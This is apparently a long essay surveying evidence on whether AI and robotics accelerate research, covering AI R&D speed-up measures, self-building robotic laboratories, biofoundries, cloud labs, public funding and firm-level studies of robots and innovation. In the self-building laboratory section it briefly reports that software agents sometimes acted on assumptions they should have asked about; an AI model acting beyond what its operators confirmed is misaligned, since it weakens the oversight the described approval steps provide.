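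By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the recent gains of the company's Gemini models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* also reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions.

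The two statements can both be true. If β for software is about 1, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, a fixed research effort brings slower and slower growth. AI could therefore do a large and growing share of the research, and be a major factor in the gains, while the pace of progress only held steady and Google's index showed no acceleration. Something may also have changed within two months, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a series of test scores, especially when the speaker's company benefits from appearing to be ahead.

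### Tests of research skill

Company-wide figures mix the effect of AI with the effects of other changes at the company. Researchers can instead give a model a research problem and compare its work with that of people.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests how well a model chooses experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a separate coding agent runs them. The coding agent is the same throughout, which keeps differences in programming skill out of the comparison.

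Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Comparison with the best expert attempt is more demanding than most comparisons for self-driving laboratories, which usually used random search as the reference. Computing power is also scarce in AI research, since researchers usually have more ideas than they have computing power to test.

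Models have done much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can match a recent human invention that it has never seen. The invention was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. The best attempts by recent models achieved 15 per cent of the technique's improvement, although the models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

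The results are compatible because TasteVal rewards good choices of experiment within a given task, while InnovationEval rewards an idea that makes the whole task easier. But InnovationEval has so far used only one invention for comparison, and people may have tried many ideas before they found it. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of that invention.

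### Why the measures differ

Some figures from AI companies are far higher than METR's factor of two. Staff at Anthropic say informally that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times. Cotra argues that we should expect figures of about this size if progress has doubled.

Researchers supply only part of the progress in AI. A model gets better when the company uses more computation to train it and when researchers find ways to get more out of each unit of computation. Suppose each supplied half of the original rate of progress. To double the total rate without faster growth in training compute, researchers would have to make improvements three times as fast, raising their contribution from half of the original rate to one and a half times that rate. If they had supplied two thirds of the original rate, they would have to make improvements 2.5 times as fast.

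Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, and only labour increases, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for improvement two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times the labour.

Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra therefore puts the figure at about ten, but warns that it could be substantially higher or lower.

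The argument explains why a large speed-up of researchers may produce only a modest speed-up of research. Its estimate of the speed-up is fragile because it depends heavily on labour's assumed share of the research input. If that share were two thirds instead of half, making improvements three times as fast would take only about five times the labour. The estimate's agreement with the figure of 12 that staff report is suggestive at best, because people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken them in other circumstances.

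Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In one simple model, output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, eight times the code gives twice the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may write longer programs to do the same thing. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with the conclusion.

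| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AECI at Anthropic | Quality of finished models | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before |
| Google's internal index | Quality of finished models | Rising at a steady rate |
| Staff reports at Anthropic | Researchers' labour | About 12 times as fast |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Programming | 8 times as much |
| TasteVal | Choice of experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt |
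| InnovationEval | Invention of a training method | 15 per cent of the human gain |

Only the first two rows measure the pace of progress, and they come from different companies that use different indexes. The other rows each measure one input or one step, and a gain in one step produces a smaller gain in the final result.

A randomised trial, in which some programmers use AI and others do not, would avoid many of these difficulties. METR (2026) tried to update an earlier trial of this kind and found that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably gained the least from AI, so the trial would underestimate its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who had several agents working at once.

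The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic is therefore fairly good, although most of it is private. It does not yet show that each speedup leads to further speedups. The explosion condition in growth theory requires each gain to bring a larger one, and METR's estimate compares only two periods. A company whose pace doubled once and then held steady would produce much the same figure as one whose pace was still rising. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks.

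### A laboratory that builds its own capabilities

In robotics, researchers have shown that AI can do several of the jobs involved in improving a robotic system, but they have seldom measured how much this speeds up the work.

Setting up a robotic laboratory for a new experiment usually takes specialists a lot of time. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents that use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do much of this work. A user gives the agents a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, the equipment's model numbers where available, and the addresses software uses to control each device.

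The agents first build a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory in which they can try things safely. They identify each instrument in the photographs and look for an existing 3D model of it. If there is none, they build a rough one from the manufacturer's documents and pictures, compare it with the photographs and correct the shape. They add working doors and drawers, then put all the models into one scene. A camera on the robot's wrist takes pictures from several positions, and the agents shift the simulated equipment until the scene matches these pictures. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agents only have to change the address to send a command to the real laboratory.

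Next, the agents work out the robot skills that the experiment needs. They try different sequences of actions in simulation, and planning software finds paths for the arm that avoid collisions. Carrying a plate across the room often works on the real robot straight away, but gripping the plate or fitting it into a slot often fails at first because the simulation only has to be wrong by a millimetre. An agent then experiments with these movements on the real robot. It might line up the plate by camera, lower it until the force sensor registers contact, move it sideways a little and continue lowering it once the force drops.

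The hardest example was an instrument for analysing liquids, designed for people to load by hand. The robot had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer, work out how far it had opened and set down a plate to within a millimetre. The finished procedure has 28 arm movements and four gripper actions.

An agent that reasons about every movement is too slow for chemistry, because reactions continue while it reasons. Once a procedure works repeatedly, the agent therefore writes it as a Python script with fixed actions, sensor checks and instructions for recovering from known problems. The script runs without the language model, which takes over again only if something happens that the script does not cover. Later tasks can reuse the scripts, which could make each new laboratory easier to set up than the last.

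Bai and colleagues tested the whole process by making quantum dots out of cadmium sulfide. An agent wrote a program of 236 commands for a liquid-handling robot, checked it in a simulator and locked the file against later changes. The robot filled a plate of 96 wells with different mixtures. In 19 further stages, an arm on a rail carried the plate to a sealing machine, set it down to get a better grip and loaded it into an instrument that kept it at 60 °C and measured its light for eight hours. The brightest wells were among those with the least acidic solution.

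The experiment was simple. It tested 48 combinations of four acidity levels, four amounts of a stabilising chemical and three amounts of a sulfur compound. No result determined a later test, so by King's definition it was laboratory automation rather than a self-driving laboratory. Its novelty was that software had done most of the setup.

People still chose the goal, mixed the stock solutions, pipetted them into the plate that the robot drew from and put that plate in place. An operator approved the plan before it ran, and users also had to approve trial and error on the real machines. People could stop everything at any time with a separate control. During development, agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have asked about, and sometimes disagreed with one another until a person stepped in.

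In a second laboratory, which already ran light-driven reactions, the agents took about 90 minutes to build a digital twin and a model of 28 liquid channels. After calibration, the model predicted the liquid's arrival time to within 1.4 seconds on 12 journeys of five to ten minutes each. This is good evidence that the agents can learn a useful model of a machine from measurements. But an operator had to help them find the right depth for a needle, which they could not judge from the cameras.

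Bai and colleagues do not report how long engineers would have taken to do the same work, or whether the tenth new task went faster than the first. Several of the more ambitious examples, including a robot that carries samples between floors, exist only in simulation.

### AI-written programs, self-gathered data and new bodies

Other research tests AI on particular parts of robot development, such as writing the reward, the formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. With a bad reward, a robot can learn the wrong behaviour, such as falling forward quickly instead of running. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write rewards as computer code. Simulated robots trained with each version, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the code. Across 29 simulated environments, its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of tasks.

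Newer models can also control a robot more directly, by choosing its actions or by writing the program that chooses them. Bai and colleagues cite a series of tests of GPT-6 Astra from autumn 2026, some in simulation and some on real robots. In one of them, *Fewer tokens, better action* (2026), the robot's programs check their own outcomes. The paper reports a 14 per cent higher success rate with 65 per cent less text for the model to process. The saving matters because slow reasoning forced Bai and colleagues to turn their robot's skills into scripts.

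Robots can also gather some of their own training data. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robots that first learned from human demonstrations and then practised jobs such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Software estimated which actions had brought the job closer to success, and the robots were then trained to favour those actions. On some of the hardest jobs, this more than doubled how much work the robots finished in a given time and roughly halved their failures. The process was only partly automatic, because people took control to correct the robots when they went wrong.

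AI has had a smaller role in designing robots' bodies. In *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, Kim, Wang and Rus (2025) used the kind of AI that generates images to propose new shapes for parts of a small jumping robot. A simulator tested the proposals, and the best ones guided the next round. The team then built a robot from the results, and it jumped 41 per cent higher than the one they had designed themselves. The researchers had chosen the type of robot and the parts to change, so the AI improved a design rather than inventing one.

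The self-building laboratory went further in one respect, because its robots installed what the software had designed. An agent designed a plastic holder with three openings to keep vials steady while a device stirred them, and had a 3D printer make it. A robot arm picked up the holder, adjusted its angle, pressed it into an empty slot and later put a vial in it. A vial holder is a very simple object, but one system identified the missing part, designed it and put it to use.

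### Why the loop in robotics is likely to be slower

One robot working day and night would need a week to test a new way of gripping in 1,000 trials of ten minutes each. Ten robots would need 17 hours, but would cost about $310,000 at the average price of an industrial robot. A simulator running 1,000 copies at normal speed would finish in ten minutes, and could finish sooner on faster chips. Large AI models also take a long time to train, and computing power for AI experiments is expensive, but researchers can often try an idea on a small model first.

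Copying a software improvement costs almost nothing, and this includes improvements to a robot's control program, so a better way of folding laundry could reach every robot of the same type overnight. A better gripper has to be manufactured and fitted to each robot. The feedback loop in robotics therefore has a fast part and a slow part, and how much the slow part matters depends on whether control or hardware limits what robots can do.

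Trial and error also wears out real machines. A real robot arm may need repairs after one crash, while a simulated arm can crash repeatedly without damage. Bai and colleagues limited their robots' speed and made them stop after unexpected contact, which protects people and equipment but slows each trial.

The largest difference may be in checking results. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers tasks where a computer can mark the answer. In a laboratory, a robot may be unable to detect whether it has succeeded. Some of Bai and colleagues' devices could fail without sending an error message. Their robot also could not learn fine insertion until it had a force sensor, because cameras did not show what happened at the point of contact. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern across science, citing a report by Google, Google DeepMind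 and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, so robotics research that uses it has progressed most like AI research. It works well for walking, jumping and carrying things, and less well for contact between objects, where small errors matter. Progress in AI can still speed up robotics through better control programs and simulators, but this would become a feedback loop only if the better robots then sped up research on AI or robots.

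None of these robotics studies measures a complete loop, in which robots help develop a better robot that then speeds up the next round of development. Fanuc's robots help make more robots, but people design the new models. Physical Intelligence measured how much its robots improved with practice, not whether the improved robots sped up its research. Bai and colleagues say the next step for their own system is to measure successive cycles. To do this, they would have to give it a series of new tasks and record the engineering hours and number of human interventions each one required. They would also need a second group of agents that started every task without the stored scripts, since a newer language model could make the later tasks easier even if the scripts didn't help.

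## Robotic laboratories in daily use: work, cost and access

Software agents have begun to set up robots for new experiments, but in most laboratories people still do that job, along with the loading, cleaning and repairs. The time robots free for invention depends partly on how much of this work they create.

### The routine work that robots add

Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues (2023), in *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour*, studied this work in synthetic biology, where researchers redesign living things to give them new abilities. They observed scientists in their laboratories and used interviews and survey data.

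Ribeiro and colleagues found that dull tasks persisted, even though robots are supposed to take them over and leave scientists more time for ideas. The University of Manchester's *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?* summarises two reasons. Manual or mental chores take up more working time (amplification), and the kinds of chores change (diversification).

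Ribeiro, in *When AI complicates our work instead of simplifying it*, describes how robots added both data work and maintenance work. Robots let scientists test more hypotheses and more small variations on each experiment, which produced more data to check, standardise and share. Scientists also had to train the robots to do procedures previously done by hand, and then prepare, supervise and repair them. The scientists who did these jobs rated their own workload higher than their managers' workload. Managers spend less time in the laboratory and may not notice the extra work, and scientists are rewarded for papers and grants rather than for clean data or a working robot.

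A robot can increase a scientist's total routine work and still be useful, because it can reduce the work needed for each experiment. Suppose a scientist used to run 100 experiments a year by hand, with an hour of chores for each, and now runs 1,000 with a robot and 12 minutes of chores for each. The chores have doubled from 100 hours to 200, but each experiment takes only a fifth as much of the scientist's time. The scientist has reason to complain about the extra chores even though the laboratory has reason to keep the robot. Watching people work can show how they spend their time, but not whether the 900 additional experiments led to a discovery.

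### Experiments that nobody watches

For *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) interviewed nine people who build, run or use biofoundries, which are centralised, highly automated biology laboratories. There are only about 40 biofoundries in the world.

Unlike an experiment at the bench, which a biologist can adjust while it is under way, a biofoundry run is hard to interrupt, so users have to anticipate everything that might go wrong. Biofoundry users usually get the experiment working by hand before translating it into steps for the robot. Written protocols are a poor starting point because, as one founder said, people write down only what they need to remember. The robot's limits can also affect the science. Some researchers chose arrangements that needed less robot movement over ones they might have preferred at the bench.

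Automation also makes failures harder to trace. One user could tell by smell when a yeast culture had gone wrong, since healthy yeast smells of beer and spoiled yeast smells of garbage. After an automated run, he might have only the final result. The machines keep detailed records, in which a sudden drop in a pipette's pressure shows that it has failed. But the head of a commercial biofoundry said that customers seldom look at these records and instead complain to their account manager.

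Other faults never appear in the records. A robot may set a plate of bacteria on a heater that reads the correct 42 °C, while a small gap under the plate keeps the bacteria cooler. An interviewee who had done the same step in a water bath said he would suspect the heating first. Another had seen cells stop growing after a change in the brand of plastic pipette tips.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common these problems are. But three of the interviewees had founded a biofoundry, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

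### Breakdowns and trust in the results

A-Lab still runs through the night, although its claim to have made novel materials did not hold up. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop the work. When the robots can't reset themselves, a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and tries to fix the problem using the laboratory's cameras. The builders once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could press its start button.

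Small faults matter because a night's work involves many steps. Suppose each sample needs 30 robot movements and each movement succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. A single sample then has a 97 per cent chance of finishing without a fault, but a run of 20 samples has only a 55 per cent chance.

Sisson also reports that A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In its 17-day run, A-Lab processed about 21 samples a day, so the comparison would hold only if a person took nearly five days per sample. The laboratory may have become faster since then, or the estimate may include planning and analysis, but the figure of 100 should not be read as a measured speedup.

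*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026), a plan for the field, argues that checking a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. It also says that no system has yet made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from start to finish. Adam's findings about yeast genes come close, but whether they count depends on how much human help is allowed.

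They propose that a machine's freedom to act should depend on the cost and reversibility of the action, and should grow only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* rates full autonomy as an unacceptable risk at large national facilities, where a failure is expensive and every visiting team brings a different experiment.

### A natural experiment with a games console

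Laboratories choose whether to buy robots, and those that do may already be richer or more ambitious. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, studied a case where automation arrived unexpectedly. In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox console. Within about a week a Spanish student had written free software that connected it to other devices, and researchers began to use it.

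Kinect automated much of the work of tracking movement in three dimensions for research. Specialist engineers used to write their own programs to clean up camera images and infer depth. Kinect cost $150, while earlier 3D cameras cost $10,000 to $20,000.

Furman and Teodoridis used publications in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. They compared two groups with similar researchers who did not work on motion sensing. One group had published on motion sensing before Kinect, and the other did so only afterwards. They matched researchers on their earlier output, number of co-authors and range of topics. The effect of Kinect is then the change in each group minus the change in its matched researchers:

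effect = (group after − group before) − (matched after − matched before)

| | Published on motion sensing before Kinect | Began only after Kinect |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year, before and after | 1.18, then 1.25 | 1.07, then 1.68 |
| Papers a year by matched researchers | 1.21, then 1.15 | 1.09, then 1.02 |
| Estimated effect on papers | 9% more | 65% more |
| Estimated effect on different topics covered | 5% more | 43% more |

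For the experienced group, the formula gives 0.07 + 0.06, or about 0.13 extra papers a year. The percentages come from a fuller model that also accounts for each person's career stage. Weighting papers by citations gave similar results, so the extra papers were not obviously worse. The newcomers also published 36 per cent more on subjects other than motion sensing. One newcomer who had worked on sound waves went on to detect seizures in infants by combining sound and video.

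The 65 per cent figure is probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis defined the newcomers by what they did after Kinect appeared. Suppose every paper written after 2010 had a 5 per cent chance of involving motion sensing. Someone who wrote two papers would have a 10 per cent chance of counting as a newcomer, and someone who wrote ten would have a 40 per cent chance. People whose output had risen would therefore be more likely to count as newcomers, even if Kinect had done nothing for them.

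The 9 per cent is more reliable, since people joined that group before the launch. But the main analysis covers only researchers who published both before and after Kinect, so it would miss any specialist who left research because of the sensor. Computer vision also advanced for other reasons in those years, although the rise in output began straight after the launch.

Kinect is a sensor and does not handle samples, so the result may not carry over to pipetting robots. The result is still among the best evidence that automating one task can change what researchers work on as well as how much they publish, which makes such automation more like a new method of invention than a cheaper way to run experiments.

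### What laboratories have and what they want

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2023 survey of materials researchers that received 102 responses. Efficiency was by far the most common reason to automate. Researchers with the most automation experience cared more about doing things they could not do before, which suggests that the appeal of robots changes once people have them.

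The survey asked experimenters to name the slowest step in their work. Answers ranged from making polymers to assembling battery cells and analysing data, so no single machine would help everyone. Of the 55 who answered, 64 per cent wanted that step automated. Some of the others said the step would be hard for robots, or that their main delays were outside the laboratory.

Only 26 per cent of 54 experimenters were comfortable with automating all of their research. The rest wanted to keep doing tasks such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data themselves. Many respondents also preferred not to automate dangerous tasks, which surprised Hung and colleagues. People usually share the room with the robot, and a robot that has not learned to recognise a spill could endanger them.

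Hung and colleagues rate laboratory autonomy from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, with full autonomy. They found most discovery laboratories at levels 0 to 2 and only a few at level 3. At level 2, a program might choose how to charge a set of batteries, but people must still load the batteries into the machine and start each test. Three years later, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still placed most self-driving laboratories at the lower levels of a similar scale.

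The main technical obstacle is getting equipment to work together. Single steps such as heating or mixing are often easy to automate, but linking them is hard. Most instruments still come without a standard way for software to control them, so someone has to write the connection. Robots and sample handling have also improved more slowly than the software, so even a capable program is limited to what its fixed equipment can do.

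The survey reached people by email and social media, so it probably attracted those already interested in automation. Laboratories in general may be less automated and less keen to change than these answers suggest.

### What a robotic laboratory costs

One biofoundry founder told Tian and Sterman that he had to pay somebody to "babysit" a "million-dollar robot". The average industrial robot costs about $31,000, so most of the price of a million-dollar system presumably goes towards its instruments and making them work together.

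A rough calculation shows how busy a machine like this has to be. The $1 million price and another founder's hope of doing a year's experiments in a month come from the interviews. The other figures are assumptions: the machine lasts ten years, upkeep costs a tenth of the price each year, one person looks after it full time, and that person and each researcher cost $100,000 a year.

The robot costs $300,000 a year: $100,000 each for wear, upkeep and the person who tends it. Shortening a project from 12 months to one saves 11 months of a researcher's time, or about $92,000. The saving is smaller if the researcher first has to adapt the experiment to the robot.

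| Time spent adapting the experiment | Saving per project | Projects a year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it repeats an earlier one | $92,000 | 4 |
| 3 months | $67,000 | 5 |
| 6 months | $42,000 | 8 |

A research group with one or two such projects a year would lose money on its own machine, but a facility that served eight groups could cover its costs. Agents that set up new experiments would help most in the bottom row. The calculation includes only researchers' time. It leaves out materials, failed runs and the value of getting an answer sooner, which may matter more to a drug company than wages do.

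Groups that can't keep a machine busy can rent time on one. In a cloud laboratory, the customer writes the experiment as code, and robots and technicians at a central site carry it out. Emerald Cloud Lab, a Californian company, sells this service by subscription. In 2021, Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million cloud laboratory with the company. On the assumptions above, a group with two projects a year that each take three months to adapt could pay up to $133,000 for a subscription before it would do better working by hand.

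Remote access still requires skilled staff. The head of one cloud biofoundry found that drug companies wanted experts to run the equipment as well as access to it, so the company now has a team that adapts customers' methods for them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a language-model agent that learned a cloud laboratory's programming language from its manual and then ran chemical reactions there. Such agents could make access cheaper, but they also make it easier for someone to order a dangerous experiment from another country. Analysts have proposed that cloud laboratories check who their customers are.

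Cheap equipment can also widen access. In 2022, Sterling Baird and Taylor Sparks described a complete teaching version of a self-driving laboratory that costs less than $100. A program adjusts coloured lights, reads a light sensor and searches for the settings that match a target. Students can use it to learn how a program chooses experiments, though it makes no materials. A laboratory can also automate one step at a time. R&D World's *The self-driving lab* describes such a plan for synthetic biology, where full automation is too expensive and complex for most laboratories.

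### Public programmes and private money

In the United States, a presidential order of November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' computers, data and automated equipment. The Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for the mission that December, though robots account for only part of the work. AI-driven autonomous laboratories were later added to the mission's official challenges, which number 26, and the department has invited proposals for shared robotic test sites. In 2025 the National Science Foundation announced up to $100 million for a network of cloud laboratories that researchers could program remotely. In July 2026 Ferreira da Silva and colleagues still described that network as a future project.

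Canada's federal government awarded C$200 million in 2023 to the Acceleration Consortium, a group based at the University of Toronto that builds self-driving laboratories. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed about £500,000 to each of 12 projects to build AI scientists that can run experiments. In China, public institutions run a large biofoundry in Shenzhen and a robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China. In 2023 the robot used material from Martian meteorites to make a catalyst for producing oxygen.

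Private investors can outspend most of these programmes. Lila Sciences has raised about $500 million for robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first round, roughly twice the Canadian grant. These sums reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence of what the laboratories have found. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies had published little peer-reviewed evidence by July 2026.

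Building more laboratories will not necessarily enable them to work together. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues set 14 goals for connecting laboratories. A year later, by their own provisional count, none was complete, six were partly met, seven were still open and one had changed. Goals that depended mainly on better AI had advanced fastest, while those that required institutions to cooperate had advanced least. Europe does not yet have fast networks between laboratories and the main computing centres.

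### Who gains, and what they need to learn

The break-even table suggests that well-funded groups with many similar experiments have the most to gain from owning robots. Cheap tools can spread the gains more widely. Kinect, a cheap motion sensor, helped people from outside motion sensing enter the field. Their share of new authors in the database rose from 1 per cent before the launch to 2.5 per cent in 2014. Established specialists also benefited, and the most specialised of them widened their range of topics the most.

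A tool that broadens each person's research can still narrow a whole field if everyone moves towards the same topics. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a large analysis which found that researchers who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while the range of topics scientists study collectively shrinks. Furman and Teodoridis measured individuals, so their result is compatible with this finding.

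Automation also changes what a young scientist has to know. *Amphibious researchers*, a thesis on synthetic biology, takes its title from the need to understand both "wet" cells and "dry" robots. Users have to write code and read machine records, but they also need enough bench experience to recognise a result that looks wrong. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) likewise argues that self-driving laboratories increase the need for practical experience.

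Robots now do some of the work that used to give people hands-on experience. A student who has never pipetted an experiment by hand and seen it fail may not think to check for a gap under the heating plate. Simulated laboratories could provide some of the practice, but Ferreira da Silva and colleagues' goals of a national education consortium and virtual laboratories are still unmet.

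## Company and patent records: do firms with robots invent more?

Companies have used factory robots for decades, and surveys, annual reports and patent files record what those companies invented in that time. Economists can therefore compare thousands of firms, many more than any study of laboratories has covered. But the robots in these records mostly weld, paint or move parts, so the comparisons test whether automating production affects invention, not whether robots help researchers in the laboratory.

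Using robots could either increase or reduce how much a company invents. A robot arm that switches easily between tasks might make prototypes and small batches cheaper, and savings on production might pay for more research. But a company that has put money and engineers' time into a robot line has less of both for designing new products, and it has a good reason to keep making whatever the line makes well.

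### Who invents robots, and what prompts them

A new robot is a product innovation for the company that sells it and a process innovation for the company that buys it, since the buyer gets a new way of making its existing goods. Keisner, Raffo and Wunsch-Vincent (2016), in *Robotics*, studied the sellers, using patent records up to about 2012. Robots made up 0.13 per cent of the world's patents in 1980, 0.53 per cent in 1993 and 0.6 per cent in 2011. China's share of robot patents rose from 2 per cent in 2000 to 37 per cent in 2011, while Japan's fell from 45 to 10 per cent.

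Toyota filed the most robot patents after 1995, with 4,189, followed by Samsung and Honda. Car and electronics companies also buy most robots, so the companies that invent robots are often large users of them. However, the patent search included codes for controlling road vehicles, so some of Toyota's patents may be for driving aids.

Patent searches give very different totals for robot inventions. The figures from Keisner and colleagues imply at least 53,000 between 2000 and 2012. Guidetti and colleagues, in a newer count, found about 58,000 over the 39 years to 2018. Much of the gap presumably comes from how each team defined a robot.

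Robot makers patent partly because development is expensive and a rival can take a finished machine apart. Start-ups also patent because early investors rarely sign confidentiality agreements, and a patent lets the founders show their idea safely. Companies often keep software secret if it is hard to reconstruct from the finished robot. They can also protect it with copyright, and newcomers save money by starting from open-source programs. Some of this evidence comes from informal interviews, because nobody had surveyed robot firms on a large scale.

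Labour costs also affect how many robots people invent. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) measured how 3,236 firms responded to wages between 1997 and 2011. They identified types of machinery patent that often mention robots, numerical control or similar terms, and counted every patent of those types as automation. The wages that matter to a machine maker are the ones its customers pay, so the researchers averaged wages across 41 countries for each firm, giving more weight to countries where the firm had patented machinery before.

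Suppose Germany has half the weight in a firm's average low-skill wage. If low-skill wages rise by 2 per cent in Germany and stay the same elsewhere, the average rises by 1 per cent. Hémous and colleagues estimate that the firm would then produce 2 to 5 per cent more automation inventions. Higher wages for skilled workers had the opposite effect, probably because customers need skilled people to install and run the machines, as the University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* explains.

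The same firms' other machinery patents did not respond to wages, so a general boom in machinery is an unlikely explanation. German labour reforms between 2003 and 2005 provided another test. Economists credit the reforms with reducing labour costs, especially for low-skill workers. After the reforms, foreign firms with more business in Germany produced fewer automation inventions than firms with less.

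This response could slow a feedback loop in robotics. If robots push down the wages of the workers they compete with, customers have less reason to buy new ones. On these estimates, a 1 per cent fall in low-skill wages would reduce automation inventions by 2 to 5 per cent. Falling wages would have less effect once robots cost far less than any wage people would accept.

### Spanish firms before and after they adopted robots

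*Robot adoption and product innovation* (Antonioli, Marzucchi and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of firms that buy robots. It uses a survey of Spanish manufacturers that covers every firm with more than 200 employees and a sample of smaller ones. The survey asks whether firms use robots and whether they have introduced new or significantly improved products. The data run from 1991 to 2016, in seven periods of three or four years.

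Firms that adopted robots at some point reported new products in 28 per cent of observations, against 15 per cent for firms that never did. But the adopters also had more than three times as many employees and spent more than four times as much on research, so they might have launched more products even without robots.

Antonioli and colleagues therefore left out firms that already had robots at the start, and compared each later adopter with its own past. They subtracted the change in firms without robots over the same years from each adopter's change, much as Furman and Teodoridis did in their study of the Kinect sensor. They also adjusted for firm size, research spending, machinery investment, exports and foreign ownership. The table shows the results relative to the period just before adoption.

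| Period | Chance of introducing a new product | Number of new products |
|---|---|---|
| Five before adoption | −2.9 points | −8% |
| Four before | −0.3 points | −13% |
| Three before | +1.2 points | −2% |
| Two before | −6.1 points | −9% |
| One before | Baseline | Baseline |
| Adoption | −5.2 points | −9% |
| One after | −8.4 points | −10% |
| Two after | −14.4 points | −14% |

The fall in the last row is large, given that the firms introduced new products in only 28 per cent of the observations. It remained when Antonioli and colleagues used methods that allow for firms adopting robots at different times or giving them up later.

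But the choice of baseline makes the fall look bigger, because adopters seem to have been unusually inventive in the period just before they bought robots. Compared with the average of the four periods before that, the chance of a new product fell by about 3, 6 and 12 points, and the number of new products by only about 2, 2 and 6 per cent. The figures for those four periods are imprecise, and a joint test found no clear difference between them and the baseline. Even so, the evidence for a fall is much stronger for the second period after adoption than for the years when the robots arrived.

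As a check, Antonioli and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a firm adopts robots but has no other influence on its new products. They calculated it by multiplying the number of robots in the firm's industry in the countries it exports to by the share of its sales that goes there. If foreign competitors have robots, the technology evidently suits the industry, and the Spanish firm is under pressure to keep up.

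With this method, adopting robots lowered the chance of a new product by 60 percentage points, compared with 6 in an ordinary analysis. A fall of 60 points is not believable, because a typical adopter's chance was never as high as 60 per cent. The instrument may also affect new products in another way, since foreign rivals with robots can undercut a Spanish exporter and leave it with less money for new products, whether or not it buys robots itself. The effect stayed negative when the largest exporters were left out.

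The fall was concentrated in large firms. An asterisk in the next table marks results that would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if robots had no effect.

| Change in the chance of a new product, in points | Period of adoption | One period after | Two periods after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 employees | −1.4 | −3.1 | −6.7 |
| 50 to 249 employees | −5.7 | −5.4 | −14.4* |
| 250 employees or more | −8.0* | −15.9* | −26.0* |
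| Low-tech industries | −9.2* | −11.9* | −11.9* |
| Medium-tech industries | −1.0 | −10.5* | −18.7* |
| High-tech industries | −3.7 | −2.2 | −14.6* |

Antonioli and colleagues also conclude that the effect comes mainly from established firms outside high-tech industries, but the evidence for this is weaker. High-tech firms also became less likely to introduce a new product, although this happened later and the number of products they introduced recovered. Firms less than about eight years old had a fall of 13 points by the second period after adoption, almost the same as the oldest firms.

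### Why robots and new products might compete

Antonioli and colleagues favour the explanation that robots lead firms to spend money on capacity that they might otherwise have spent on new products. A cheaper process is worth more to a firm that makes more. Saving €1 on each unit is worth €1 million a year to a factory that makes a million units a year, but only €10,000 to one that makes 10,000. In their account, the surviving firms grow and prices fall as an industry matures, so firms gain more from producing cheaply in volume than from offering something new, and robots strengthen that incentive.

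The timing of investment fits this account. Spending on machinery and the number of new products both peaked in the period before firms adopted robots. Antonioli and colleagues suggest that firms plan their products and capacity together, then use robots to get the most out of their newly launched products.

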